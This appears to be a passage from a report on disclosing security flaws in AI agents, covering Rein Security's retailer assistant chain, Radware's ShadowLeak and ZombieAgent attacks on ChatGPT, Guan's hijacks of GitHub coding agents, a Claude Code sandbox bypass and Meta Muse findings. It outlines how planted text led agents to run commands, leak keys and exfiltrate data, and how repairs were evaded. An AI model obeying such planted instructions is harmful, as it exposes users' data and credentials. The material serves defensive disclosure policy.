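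Sometimes several developers have a similar flaw in products that don't depend on each other. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, describes research on the browsers inside coding assistants from several developers, including Microsoft and OpenAI. VS Code and Codex were still unpatched when the article appeared on 29 October. Each developer can repair only its own product, so the finder has to report to each one, and they will probably finish their repairs at different times.

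### One form for several recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to save finders from writing the same report repeatedly. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. A "yes" to the last stops the normal process and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which fields appear. Six are compulsory, and a finder can fill in up to 30.

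FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases that may need a copy, based on the AI product named in the report. The finder chooses among them, and FLARE-AI sends the report by email or directly to the recipient's system. It can also convert the report into the format that a recipient such as CERT uses. Finders who prefer to send the report themselves can download the file.

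This could save a lot of work when the same flaw affects five developers. It would help less with a case like PleaseFix. The suggestions start from the AI system, and 1Password is not an AI system, so the finder would probably have to think of it on their own. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through AI supply chains to future work.

Sending one report to many places also has risks, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore does not store reports on its servers by default, and it is designed to send full details to developers but only public information to incident databases. Recipients still apply their own rules, and one that accepts only vulnerabilities can reject a report about any other kind of flaw, even if it is well formatted.

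A finder's mistake can also spread to incident databases. The paper's sample report concerns researchers who copied part of OpenAI's models during testing, but it is marked as a real-world incident that has already caused harm. Many readers would call that a demonstration. Such labels would add more demonstrations to incident databases, as has already happened with the OECD's monitor.

It is hard to judge how widely the FLARE-AI form has been adopted. When the paper came out in 2026, the form had a working demonstration, and several organisations had committed to connecting their systems to it. The team had worked with CERT, MITRE and Hugging Face, among others, but had not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster triage. No figures on its use appear to have been published since. There is good evidence that finders need something like FLARE-AI, but not yet that it has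 changed how they report.

### A retailer's assistant, still vulnerable after 125 days

On 12 March 2026, researchers at Rein Security identified a series of flaws in a large retailer's AI shopping assistant and reported them to the retailer the next day. Rein published its findings on 16 July, 35 days after the end of the 90-day period it had allowed, and said that the flaws were still open.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes an assistant that compared products partly by reading outside websites, where attackers could plant instructions. The chat window had a filter meant to keep conversations on shopping, but the app's search box had weaker protection. Rein says it used these weaknesses to learn about the assistant's internal instructions and tools, and then to run its own code on the system behind the app.

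The last claim is the most serious, and the assistant's own output would be poor evidence for it. The retailer would need to see an effect outside the conversation, preferably one it could find in its own logs. Rein tested with a simulated phone and said it had changed no production systems, but it simulated only its own side of the connection, so any code that ran in the assistant's backend ran on a system Rein did not control.

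Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, and SecurityInfoWatch published no response from the company. The retailer may have ignored the report, disputed it, sent it to the wrong department, or been working on a fix that took longer than Rein allowed. Customers don't know whether they use the app, so they can't ask the company about it.

Rein had a commercial interest in the result because it sells security for AI agents, and it set out to show that filters which inspect only the text entering and leaving a model cannot protect an agent. The company raised $25 million in October, according to *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026). The finding may still be true, but nobody outside the two companies can check it.

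The assistant used a search service from a major cloud provider, which may also have needed the report. If one of the flaws was in that service, the retailer could not have fixed it alone, and other customers might have been exposed. The provider would have had less to contribute if the retailer's weak filtering was the only problem. SecurityInfoWatch mentions only a report to the retailer.

Before publishing, a finder who hears nothing can try another official channel, asking only for confirmation that the report has reached the security team. If a bounty platform has rated the report too low, the finder can supply results from more trials or better proof and ask for another review. It can also look for a direct contact among the developer's engineers, which helped Zenity after Perplexity had replied.

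After that, the best option is usually a coordinating body such as CERT, which accepts reports about any company's product and lets the finder stay anonymous. It can't force a developer to fix anything, but it may know whom to call, and it can keep an independent record of its attempts to reach the company. In the retailer's case, such a record could have shown whether the report reached someone able to act on it.

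## Fixes, public notices and silent repairs

A developer that accepts a report may call the flaw fixed after rewriting the faulty code, or after only adding a warning to the manual. Users often can't tell which the developer did, because developers repair many flaws in agents without announcing it.

### What a developer can change

If a breach came from an ordinary software error, correcting the code removes the cause. If Claude for Chrome checked whether a person had made each click, Manifold's forged click would fail whichever task it tried to start. A fix can still be incomplete. Amazon, for example, had to tighten the same check on library names twice. A fix can also reach users gradually. In April 2025 Tenable told OpenAI that a link could carry a prompt into ChatGPT, which would run it without the user pressing a key. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web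 Interface* records that OpenAI had released a fix to 1% of users by 22 April and to everyone by 30 April.

When a model follows instructions in text it should only read, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so developers mostly limit what a hijacked agent can do. One way is to block a route by which data leaves. ChatGPT checked image links before displaying the images, because loading an image sends a request to whoever runs the site. Tenable (2025) got past this check with Bing links, which ChatGPT allowed even though they redirect to other sites. OpenAI had not yet deployed a fix when Tenable published.

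Developers can also narrow the agent's permissions. In July, Willison (2026) described an attack in which a web page led Claude through a series of links, and the links it chose revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic stopped Claude's page-fetching tool from following links on the pages it had fetched. An attacker can't restore that ability by rewording the page. However, the change makes the tool less useful to everyone else and doesn't protect Claude's other tools.

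A confirmation step lets an agent keep an ability but requires the user to approve its use. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a safeguard called Safe Url, which tries to detect when an agent is about to send a third party information from the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Confirmation works only if the software detects the leak and the user reads the question, and there may be no user available when an agent runs on a schedule.

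Further training makes the model more likely to refuse, which is probably part of the reason newer models do better in tests like Gray Swan's. It lowers the success rate of attacks but doesn't guarantee that any particular attack will fail. A new warning in the documentation doesn't change the product and protects only deployers who read it and can follow it.

A useful test of a repair is whether it would still work if the attacker rewrote the planted text from scratch. Correcting code or removing a permission usually passes this test, but only for the function it covers. Training the model might not pass, and blocking a route works only until someone finds another.

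### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Two reports on ChatGPT by the security company Radware show how long an attack route can stay blocked. The earlier report, *ShadowLeak*, concerns Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail account. *ShadowLeak* describes how one planted email made the agent send an employee's name and address to an outside server while researching the user's mail.

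In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's own servers sent the data out, rather than the employee's browser as in EchoLeak, so a company's network monitoring had no traffic to inspect. The researchers who found it called such attacks "nearly impossible to detect" from a business customer's side, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero click ShadowLeak vulnerability*.

The agent's training gave it some protection. The agent refused Radware's early emails, which asked openly for personal data, and some disguised versions. After Radware rewrote the email several times, the attack worked in every repeated test, though Radware did not say how many tests it ran.

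Radware reported ShadowLeak through Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI repaired the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings that month.

On 26 September, 23 days after OpenAI closed the ShadowLeak report, Radware reported another flaw, which it later named ZombieAgent. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days and forwarded the report to OpenAI. In late October, after Radware asked for an update, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware announced it on 8 January 2026.

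The ZombieAgent attack got around OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak. In ShadowLeak, the agent added stolen data to the end of a web address and opened it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives, and often logs, the full address of every page a visitor requests. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open addresses only exactly as supplied. Radware then supplied a set of complete addresses and had the agent leak the data through its choice of which to open, without breaking the new rule.

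This description of the rule is Radware's, but the *Ars Technica* article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reached the same conclusion about the result. It reported that OpenAI's measures had blocked ShadowLeak and that Radware, "with modest effort", had "effectively revived" it. OpenAI's statement that it had resolved the vulnerability was therefore true of the emails Radware had sent in June, but the agent could still follow instructions in a stranger's email and contact a stranger's server.

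Other parts of ZombieAgent were unrelated to the earlier repair. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected account such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and a connected account afterward, so false notes in the memory could make the agent return to the attacker's email in every new conversation. Radware (2026) wrote in its press release that the attack needed no user interaction. That fits the version that stole data once, but according to the company's technical account, an attacker could plant the notes only if the user shared a hostile file with ChatGPT.

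OpenAI might have learned of the gap sooner if Radware had tested the August repair, as Zenity did with Perplexity's first fix for PleaseFix.

OpenAI's later safeguard is broader because it looks for private information leaving through any link. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the independent security blog Embrace The Red, suggests also stopping an agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session, though it concedes that this would still allow small leaks. The post also warns that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the safeguard and may build features without it. Something similar seems to have happened with prompts carried in links. OpenAI protected ChatGPT's main page against them in April 2025, but in June 2026 Zenity used such a link against the Workspace Agents builder.

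### Three agents on GitHub

Radware's findings became public, but when the researcher Aonan Guan reported hijacks of three agents in 2025 and 2026, their developers paid him and made no public announcement. Guan leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs but published this work on his own website.

All three agents work on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code. Anyone can propose a change to a public project (a "pull request") or describe a problem (an "issue"). GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can start an agent whenever someone does either. The agent then reads a stranger's text in the same environment that holds the project's access keys.

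Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding vulnerabilities in proposed code changes. The tool copied the title of each pull request straight into the model's prompt (Guan, 2026, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*). He wrote a title that told Claude to run a command, and Claude ran it and posted the output publicly as a "security finding". He reported this in October 2025 and later showed Anthropic that the method could also expose keys.

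Guan then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University on the other two. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which helps projects deal with issues, published its own access key in a public comment. GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code to resolve an issue, was better protected. GitHub removed keys from the environment where the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's work for keys before publishing it, and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three using instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display. A member of the project had to assign the issue to Copilot, but would have seen only a harmless request.

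| Product | Payment | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 (November 2025) | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report and credited five finders |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | $500 (March 2026) | Called the flaw a known "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions |

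The Next Web described Google's payment as undisclosed, but Guan gives the amount. He does not describe any change Google made to its product.

Anthropic's technical change only blocked the command Guan had used to list running programs, and he pointed out that another common command would reveal the same keys. Allowing the tool only the commands it needs would have protected it better than blocking commands one at a time. Anthropic now warns in the documentation for *Claude Code Security Review* that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks". Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, quotes the rest of the advice, to review only trusted pull requests and to require a maintainer's approval before the tool runs on an outsider's work. This advice makes projects that follow it much safer, but it discourages people from using a security tool on strangers'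 code, where they may need it most.

GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue without significant risk. It reopened the report after Guan used the product's code to show that GitHub had built its key filter to prevent this kind of theft. In its final reply, GitHub thanked him for sparking "some great internal discussions" but did not say that it had repaired anything.

None of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory, and none answered Lyons's questions. Guan told her he knew that some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version". A project can set GitHub Actions to use either the newest version of a tool or one specific version. Anthropic's quick-start example uses the newest, so projects that copied it would have automatically received the update that blocked the command. Cautious teams often choose a specific version so that a malicious update can't reach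 them, and they most need a notice telling them to update.

It is unclear how many projects were at risk. By default, GitHub withholds a project's keys when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the code. Guan acknowledges this and says some projects have changed the setting, but does not estimate how many.

### Claude Code's network sandbox

In May 2026 Guan made a similar complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code's network sandbox sends all the agent's outgoing traffic through a filter on the user's computer. The filter is supposed to block every site the user has not approved, which can limit the damage if someone hijacks the agent.

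Guan found that a specially written site name could pass the filter as an approved address but connect to a different one. This affected users who had approved a group of addresses with a wildcard, such as every address ending in google.com. An attacker who also hijacked the agent could have sent passwords or source code anywhere. The flaw had existed since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team.

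Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the flaw before hearing from Guan. It had published the corrected code on 27 March 2026 and included it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan filed his report on 3 April, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate of an internal finding. A spokesperson told Lyons that "anyone can view" the change in the public code (*Even Claude agrees*, 2026).

Guan does not dispute these dates, although his own post names version 2.1.90 as the end of the exposure. He objects that Anthropic issued no advisory or CVE and did not mention the flaw in the release notes. He told Lyons that a user without a sandbox knows they don't have a boundary, but "the user with a broken sandbox thinks they do." He advised anyone with the affected settings to assume that data may have been stolen at any point during the exposure.

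Anthropic deserves credit for finding the flaw itself, and its fix removed the cause by correcting the code. But publishing a code change is a poor way to warn people. A user would have to follow a separate software library, notice one change among many and recognise that it closed a security hole. Attackers have more reason to read such changes closely, and once a fix is public they can work out the flaw and try it on people who have not updated. Thailand's emergency team ended up telling users to update.

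An earlier flaw in the same sandbox did receive a CVE. A setting meant to block all outgoing traffic instead allowed all of it, and Anthropic released a fix on 26 November 2025, according to SecurityWeek. SecurityWeek credits another researcher with the discovery, while Lyons credits Guan. The CVE covers the sandbox library but not Claude Code, the product people know they have installed. Guan asked for a CVE that named Claude Code, and Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library".

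### Who needs to be told

The best argument against a public notice is that some repairs require nothing from users. When OpenAI changes ChatGPT on its own servers, every customer has the new version at once. Scanning tools couldn't use the notice either, because they check the software installed on a company's own systems against a list of known vulnerabilities, and ChatGPT isn't installed on those systems. People who get many notices that require no action could also start to ignore the ones that do.

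The argument for silent repairs fails for software that customers run themselves. Users of Claude Code and projects pinned to one version of a GitHub tool stay vulnerable until they update, and without a CVE their scanners will not flag the old version. Even for a hosted service, a repair only prevents future attacks, and an attacker may already have taken something the customer needs to replace.

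| Product | Who installs the repair | What users may still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Look for false notes in the agent's memory |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | GitHub | Check old issues for hidden text and replace exposed keys |
| Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action | Each project, unless it always uses the newest version | Update, limit the agent's tools and replace exposed keys |
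| Claude Code | Each user or their employer | Update, and consider what the agent could reach before the update |

Developers of hosted agents could meet much of this need by publishing a short notice with the dates of exposure and a description of how they looked for earlier attacks. ChatGPT customers had particular reason to want one after ShadowLeak, because only OpenAI could have seen the data leaving.

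Public notices also let other developers check their own products. Radware published ZombieAgent in January 2026, and the attack on Claude that Willison described in July used much the same idea. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, so it may well have learned from Radware's report, but it had not fixed the flaw when the researchers tried the attack. Publication does not guarantee that competitors act in time, but without it they can learn about a flaw only by finding it themselves.

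### What the CVE rules require

The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. Under these rules, an organisation that issues CVEs must not refuse one solely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI. If every affected product runs only on the developer's servers, the record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". A developer can therefore publish a CVE for a hosted agent and tell customers they have nothing to install. Google Cloud adopted this tag when it began issuing CVEs for critical flaws it repairs centrally, according to SecurityWeek. The Dialogflow flaw that Varonis rated critical has no CVE, but Google may have rated it lower.

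Developers still have considerable freedom to decide whether to issue a CVE. The criteria Microsoft cited in 2024 recommend one, but don't require it, when a flaw could cause significant harm or when outsiders need to act or assess their risk. The sandbox flaw fits these criteria well, because users had to update, and so does Guan's finding in Claude Code Security Review. The case for ShadowLeak rests on the potential harm and on customers' need to assess what they might have lost. Neither of Radware's technical accounts mentions a CVE.

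Once a flaw is public, if the developer declines to assign a CVE or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another organisation to assign the CVE. While the flaw is still secret, a finder whose report the developer rejects must use the CVE programme's dispute process.

Prompt injection creates a harder problem, because the Root might decide that there is no vulnerability. The rules advise against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" defence as a vulnerability, so an email that fools a classifier for hostile text would probably not qualify on that ground alone. They make exceptions for a defence that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific fault in how the developer built it. There is a good case that Guan's work on Copilot meets the second exception, since GitHub's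 filter removed keys from one program and left them readable in others. ZombieAgent is arguable, but OpenAI's rule against altering addresses did nothing to stop an attacker who supplied enough of them. In unclear cases the rules favour assigning a CVE. They also let the issuer treat what remains after an incomplete fix as either a new vulnerability or part of the old one.

Anthropic was right to refuse a second CVE for the earlier sandbox flaw, because products that are vulnerable through shared code must share one identifier. But an advisory for Claude Code could have cited the library's CVE, and the CVE record could have listed Claude Code among the affected products. Either would have given Guan most of what he wanted.

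A different rule applies when products share a specification, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each vulnerable product must receive its own CVE if the specification can be used securely; otherwise, a single CVE covers them all. GitHub's installation resisted OX Security's tests, which suggests that MCP can be used securely and that the CVEs belong to the individual products. This supports Anthropic's view that the vulnerabilities were in those products.

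## When to publish: disclosure norms and deadlines

If a developer fixes a flaw without announcing it, the developer alone decides when or whether the public finds out, unless the finder publishes. Security researchers have argued since the 1990s about how long a finder should wait before publishing.

### From full disclosure to deadlines

Finders who reported flaws privately in the early 1990s often heard nothing back. Some began posting everything they knew, sometimes including working attack code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. This practice, known as full disclosure, pressured developers and told administrators what to protect, but attackers read the same lists. With purely private reporting, though, a developer faced no publicity and could put off a repair for years.

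Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes about 45 days after the first report, with or without a fix. Its 2017 guide describes disclosure as a process in which several parties need different information at different times. Two international standards cover the developer's side, though neither sets a number of days. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair in between.

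The best-known deadline, 90 days, comes from Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014. Since 2021, if the developer releases a fix in time, the team has waited another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. In July 2025, the team also began announcing the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting each flaw, without describing the flaw itself.

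Meta applies a similar rule when its engineers find a flaw in someone else's code. It expects a reply within 21 days and a fix within 90, though it may wait longer if the project's release cycle requires it.

### The case for an embargo

During an embargo, people keep using a product that the finder knows to be unsafe. The usual justification is that attackers don't know about the flaw yet, the developer will fix it, users will be able to benefit from the fix, and the flaw will stay secret until then. Any of these assumptions can fail, and some are less likely to hold for agents than for conventional software.

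#### Attackers do not already know

*SoK*, a November 2026 review of AI in vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (not the survey of agent skills with the same short title), points out that the 90-day practice presumes discovery is scarce. It cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, unpatched vulnerabilities each year. If that rate is constant, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is:

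1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365) ≈ 1.4%

When the chance is 1.4%, waiting adds very little risk for users. If the annual rate were ten times higher, the chance would be about 19%, and a finder would need a much better reason to stay silent for three months.

The estimate comes from conventional software, and researchers seem to find the same flaws more often in agents. LayerX and Manifold reported the weak boundary in Claude for Chrome within a month of each other, and Anthropic said it was already working on the problem when LayerX reported it. Anthropic had also found the flaw in Claude Code's sandbox before Guan did. These cases don't give a rate of rediscovery, since developers know their own code better than criminals do and may find it convenient to call a report a duplicate. Still, if three parties find the same weakness in one spring, a finder can't safely assume that no attacker has found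 it.

AI also makes vulnerabilities easier to find. According to *SoK*, AI agents could find, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities without human help by October 2025. Within months, models that anyone can download could find and confirm them on their own.

An embargo protects users more when the finding is hard to reproduce. Everyone in the field knows that planted text can hijack an agent, so an embargo can only keep the specific route secret. Aim spent about three months working out the route through Copilot, and publishing it early would have saved an attacker much of that work. Anyone who read the extension's code could have found Manifold's forged click, so an embargo on it would have protected less. When attackers are already using a flaw, as on ClawHub, an embargo mostly keeps the victims uninformed.

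#### A fix is coming

Some developers never promise a fix, and in those cases an embargo only delays the warning to users. Anthropic declined to change the Model Context Protocol, and most of the 67 developers in the email-agent study did not acknowledge the risk.

Where developers did repair an agent or AI service, the time they took varied enormously. One older case involves Meta's AI platform. AppSecure's *Bug Bounty Research* describes a missing ownership check that let one user see other people's prompts and AI-generated images. Meta paid $10,000 and said it had found no evidence of abuse. It had a temporary fix in place 29 days after the report, but the full fix took 119. Set beside cases from earlier sections, that is fairly ordinary:

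| Finding | Time from report to repair |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw, takeover by a website | Less than 1 day |
| ChatGPT Workspace Agents, AgentForger | 4 days |
| ChatGPT, ShadowLeak | About 7 weeks |
| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent | 81 days |
| Comet, file theft | 114 days |
| Meta AI, other users' prompts and images | 119 days |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | About 4 months |
| Google Dialogflow, Rogue Agent | About 7 months |

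Four of these eight repairs met a 90-day deadline. The eight are not a representative sample, because each became public through a finder who chose to write about it, and reports that a developer ignored are less likely to have a repair date. They still show that neither a few days nor 90 days fits every case. Under a strict 90-day rule, the Meta AI flaw would have been published in late March 2025, when the temporary fix was working and the full one was a month away, which would probably have been acceptable. EchoLeak is a harder case, because Microsoft's first fix was not enough.

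A developer may announce a fix that doesn't fully remove the flaw, so the announcement is not always the right signal to publish. *SoK* cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. The share may well be higher where the developer has only blocked one route for data to leave an agent, as OpenAI did after ShadowLeak. A finder can rewrite the planted text and repeat the attack on the repaired product to catch some of these failures before attackers read the details.

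#### Users can act

Once the developer of a hosted agent has repaired its own servers, the finder has little reason to delay publication. When the flaw is in a program that people install, attackers can use the published details against anyone who hasn't yet updated. *SoK* cites research that found a patch for such software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines in companies. Project Zero's additional 30 days help, but only the quicker updaters will have installed the patch by then.

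Users can also protect themselves before there is a fix, and more easily with agents than with most software. A company can't stop using its operating system for three months, but it can disconnect an agent from the mailbox or require approval for every action. A finder can recommend such a step without explaining the attack. Advising Claude for Chrome users to turn off "Act without asking" until further notice would have reduced the danger from forged clicks and revealed little to an attacker. A warning would have been less useful for EchoLeak, since Ravia knew of no setting that would have stopped it and the only sure protection was to stop using Copilot.

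#### The secret will hold

Each additional person who knows about a flaw can reveal it, deliberately or not. 1Password outlined the attack on its vault two weeks before Perplexity released its protections.

Publishing a repair can also reveal the vulnerability. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit, so embargoes in open-source projects protect less than they used to. A change to public code is one such clue, and Anthropic's corrected sandbox code was public for four days before users could install the repaired version of Claude Code. Madhavapeddy recommends patching and releasing faster. Projects can also prepare a repair privately and publish the code, the new version and the advisory together.

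Outsiders can't see code changes in a hosted agent, so a flaw in one can stay secret longer than a flaw in an open-source agent. However, users of a hosted agent usually have less need for secrecy once the vendor has fixed the flaw.

### Three disclosures about Meta Muse

Three findings about Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, reached the public in three different ways in the autumn of 2026. Muse launched in the United States on 8 September and can use a person's email, calendar and shopping accounts. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud. A program called Sentinel checks what the agent sends out, and Meta keeps the user's stored logins where the agent can't access them.

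#### Patrick Wardle and the Mac app

Meta released a Mac version of Muse on 17 September. Four days later the security researcher Patrick Wardle, founder of the Objective-See Foundation, published code that could take over the app. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) explains that an undocumented setting controlled where the app sent dictated requests. Malware already running on the Mac could change that setting to receive the user's words, add its own instructions and capture the token used to sign in to the account. Wardle used the token to make Muse report the location of his own iPhone.

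Wardle had not told Meta about the flaw before going public. He said he chose full disclosure to warn users of the danger and because he believed publicity often gets such flaws fixed soonest. Meta did fix this one quickly. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that Meta removed the setting within a day and that Wardle confirmed the patch on 22 September. Earlier that day, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) had described Meta as informed but without a patch. This doesn't contradict Wardle, who said only that he had not reported the flaw before publishing.

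Meta's David Singleton called the flaw a local privilege escalation, not a remote exploit. Wardle agreed that the attack could not break into a Mac by itself, but noted that a stranger could trick a user into pasting a single command that would start it. Both descriptions are accurate. Publishing early was less dangerous than it would have been for an attack by email, because the attacker first had to get code running on the person's computer, and anyone who can do that can already do a lot of harm.

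Users learned from Wardle's post that he had not broken Meta's cloud protections and that, in his tests, the assistant drafted messages but did not send them. He also advised people not to install Muse, advice they could follow immediately. But attackers received working code at the same time as Meta. Removing the setting stopped new attacks of this kind but could not by itself recover a token already stolen.

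#### The bounty report that leaked

An outside researcher reported a flaw in Meta's Muse through the company's bounty programme. The flaw could let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, where Muse keeps data including emails and files. The Information made it public on 25 September, after reviewing an internal Meta incident report. The Express Tribune carried Reuters' account of the story as *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). Meta had first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of its five levels, and was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse.

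The story gives no date for the report or for any repair, so readers cannot tell how fast Meta acted. Users also could not work out whether the flaw had exposed their data, or for how long. The researcher and Meta kept the details to themselves, in line with coordinated disclosure, but a leak revealed that the flaw existed. Users got an alarming headline and a general warning instead of an advisory with dates and instructions.

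Meta's own staff had found other serious flaws before the launch. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that these could let someone break out of a Muse virtual machine. According to a Meta source and internal documents, at least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases. Engineers began urgent repairs on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and the public heard about them on 5 October. The source complained of "half-baked protections being rushed out", while a spokesperson said Meta was proud of its work to make Muse safe.

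Disclosure deadlines are little help in such a case, because they depend on an outside finder who can publish if the developer does not act, and Meta's own engineers found these flaws. At least one flaw was related to a weakness in Linux's virtualisation software that became known in July, so outsiders may have had a lead. Meta's bounty programme offers $300,000 for an escape from the virtual machine, which gives outsiders a strong reason to look for more such flaws.

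#### NebuSec's chain

The security firm NebuSec published the most serious attack of the three on 20 November. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that once Muse had opened a malicious web page, the page could alter the user's conversations and stored memories and copy them to an outside server without any request for approval.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, breaks the attack into three steps. A flaw in Muse's built-in browser let a web page run code when the agent exported it as a PDF. Sentinel misclassified certain outgoing requests and let the data through. A flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, then gave the researchers full control of the virtual machine, including the stored logins and Sentinel itself. The researchers did not get into other users' machines or the underlying server.

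NebuSec said that it had reported all the flaws to Muse's team and that the team had fixed them before publication. Meta did not confirm this publicly. Nobody published the date of the report, but Muse had been available for 73 days when NebuSec published its findings. If the firm began its work after the launch, the report and the repairs fit within a normal 90-day embargo.

NebuSec also said that each of Muse's controls had worked as designed. That claim is hard to accept in Sentinel's case, because its main job was to stop unapproved data from leaving. In its write-up, NebuSec explained how the attack worked but did not say whether anyone had accessed user data before the repair, so Muse users could not tell from it whether they had been affected.

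#### What the comparison supports

| | Wardle | Bounty report | NebuSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needed | Code running on the user's Mac | Not described in press reports | A web page that Muse opened |
| When Meta knew | 21 September, with everyone else | Before 25 September | Before 20 November |
| When Meta repaired it | Within a day | No date given | Before publication, according to NebuSec |
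| How the public learned | Wardle's own post and code | A leaked incident report | NebuSec's own write-ups |

Wardle got the quickest documented repair, but his case is weak evidence that publicity makes repairs faster. Meta only had to delete a setting, whereas NebuSec's chain ran through a browser, a security monitor and an operating system. OpenClaw's volunteers fixed a similarly simple flaw within 24 hours of a private report. Meta might have been just as quick if Wardle had written to it first and given it, say, a week before publishing.

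The NebuSec attack would have been the worst to publish without warning, because it required no malware and could reach every account connected to Muse. The bounty case shows a drawback of silence, although Meta could have avoided most of it by posting a short notice on the day of the repair. On this evidence, reporting privately and then publishing the full details served users best, even though NebuSec's write-up lacked the dates.

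### Evidence on time to fix and time to attack

*SoK* found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack. Disclosure deadlines would need to change if AI were speeding up attacks or repairs across the industry. The paper compared common predictions about this with a decade of records, including more than 300,000 CVE entries and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities did more than double in 2026, and a larger share were critical or high in severity.

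In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a set of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these firms with Chinese and Russian technology companies that could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure was 1.4% before the launch and fell by 0.9 percentage points.

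Much of the drop in the share of vulnerabilities that were exploited reflects the larger number of disclosures, because the number exploited did not change. The result does show that publishing many more vulnerabilities did not lead to more attacks on them. Mosk also cautions that the data cover developers' fixes, not whether users installed them.

For several reasons, all this can be true at the same time as Madhavapeddy's argument and AI labs' warnings that exploits could follow fixes within hours, even though they seem to conflict.

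Most vulnerabilities are never attacked, so a few very fast attacks barely change an average. An attacker with an AI agent might exploit one popular library on the day its fix is released while thousands of other flaws go unused. The figures also measure different things. Writing an exploit, or checking which servers are vulnerable, comes before a successful attack and may never lead to one. Madhavapeddy is concerned with clues that become public before the official disclosure, whereas the studies usually count from the disclosure. An attack between the two would appear in the records, if at all, as one that began before disclosure.

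The data on repairs may also lag. A flaw enters the record only when someone publishes it, and the slowest repairs of 2026 were still unfinished when the studies appeared. Mosk cites Anthropic's statement that its partners found over 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical in the first month, most of which were still undisclosed at the time. If many of those take a year to fix, the average repair time for 2026 will rise.

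The two studies provide little evidence about hosted agents because they rely heavily on CVE records, and many flaws in hosted agents never get a CVE record. An attack by planted email would also leave most of its traces in the developer's logs, which outsiders can't see. The studies are good evidence that deadlines don't warrant general panic, but they can't show how quickly criminals copy a published attack on a product like ChatGPT or Muse.

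### Rules that forbid publication

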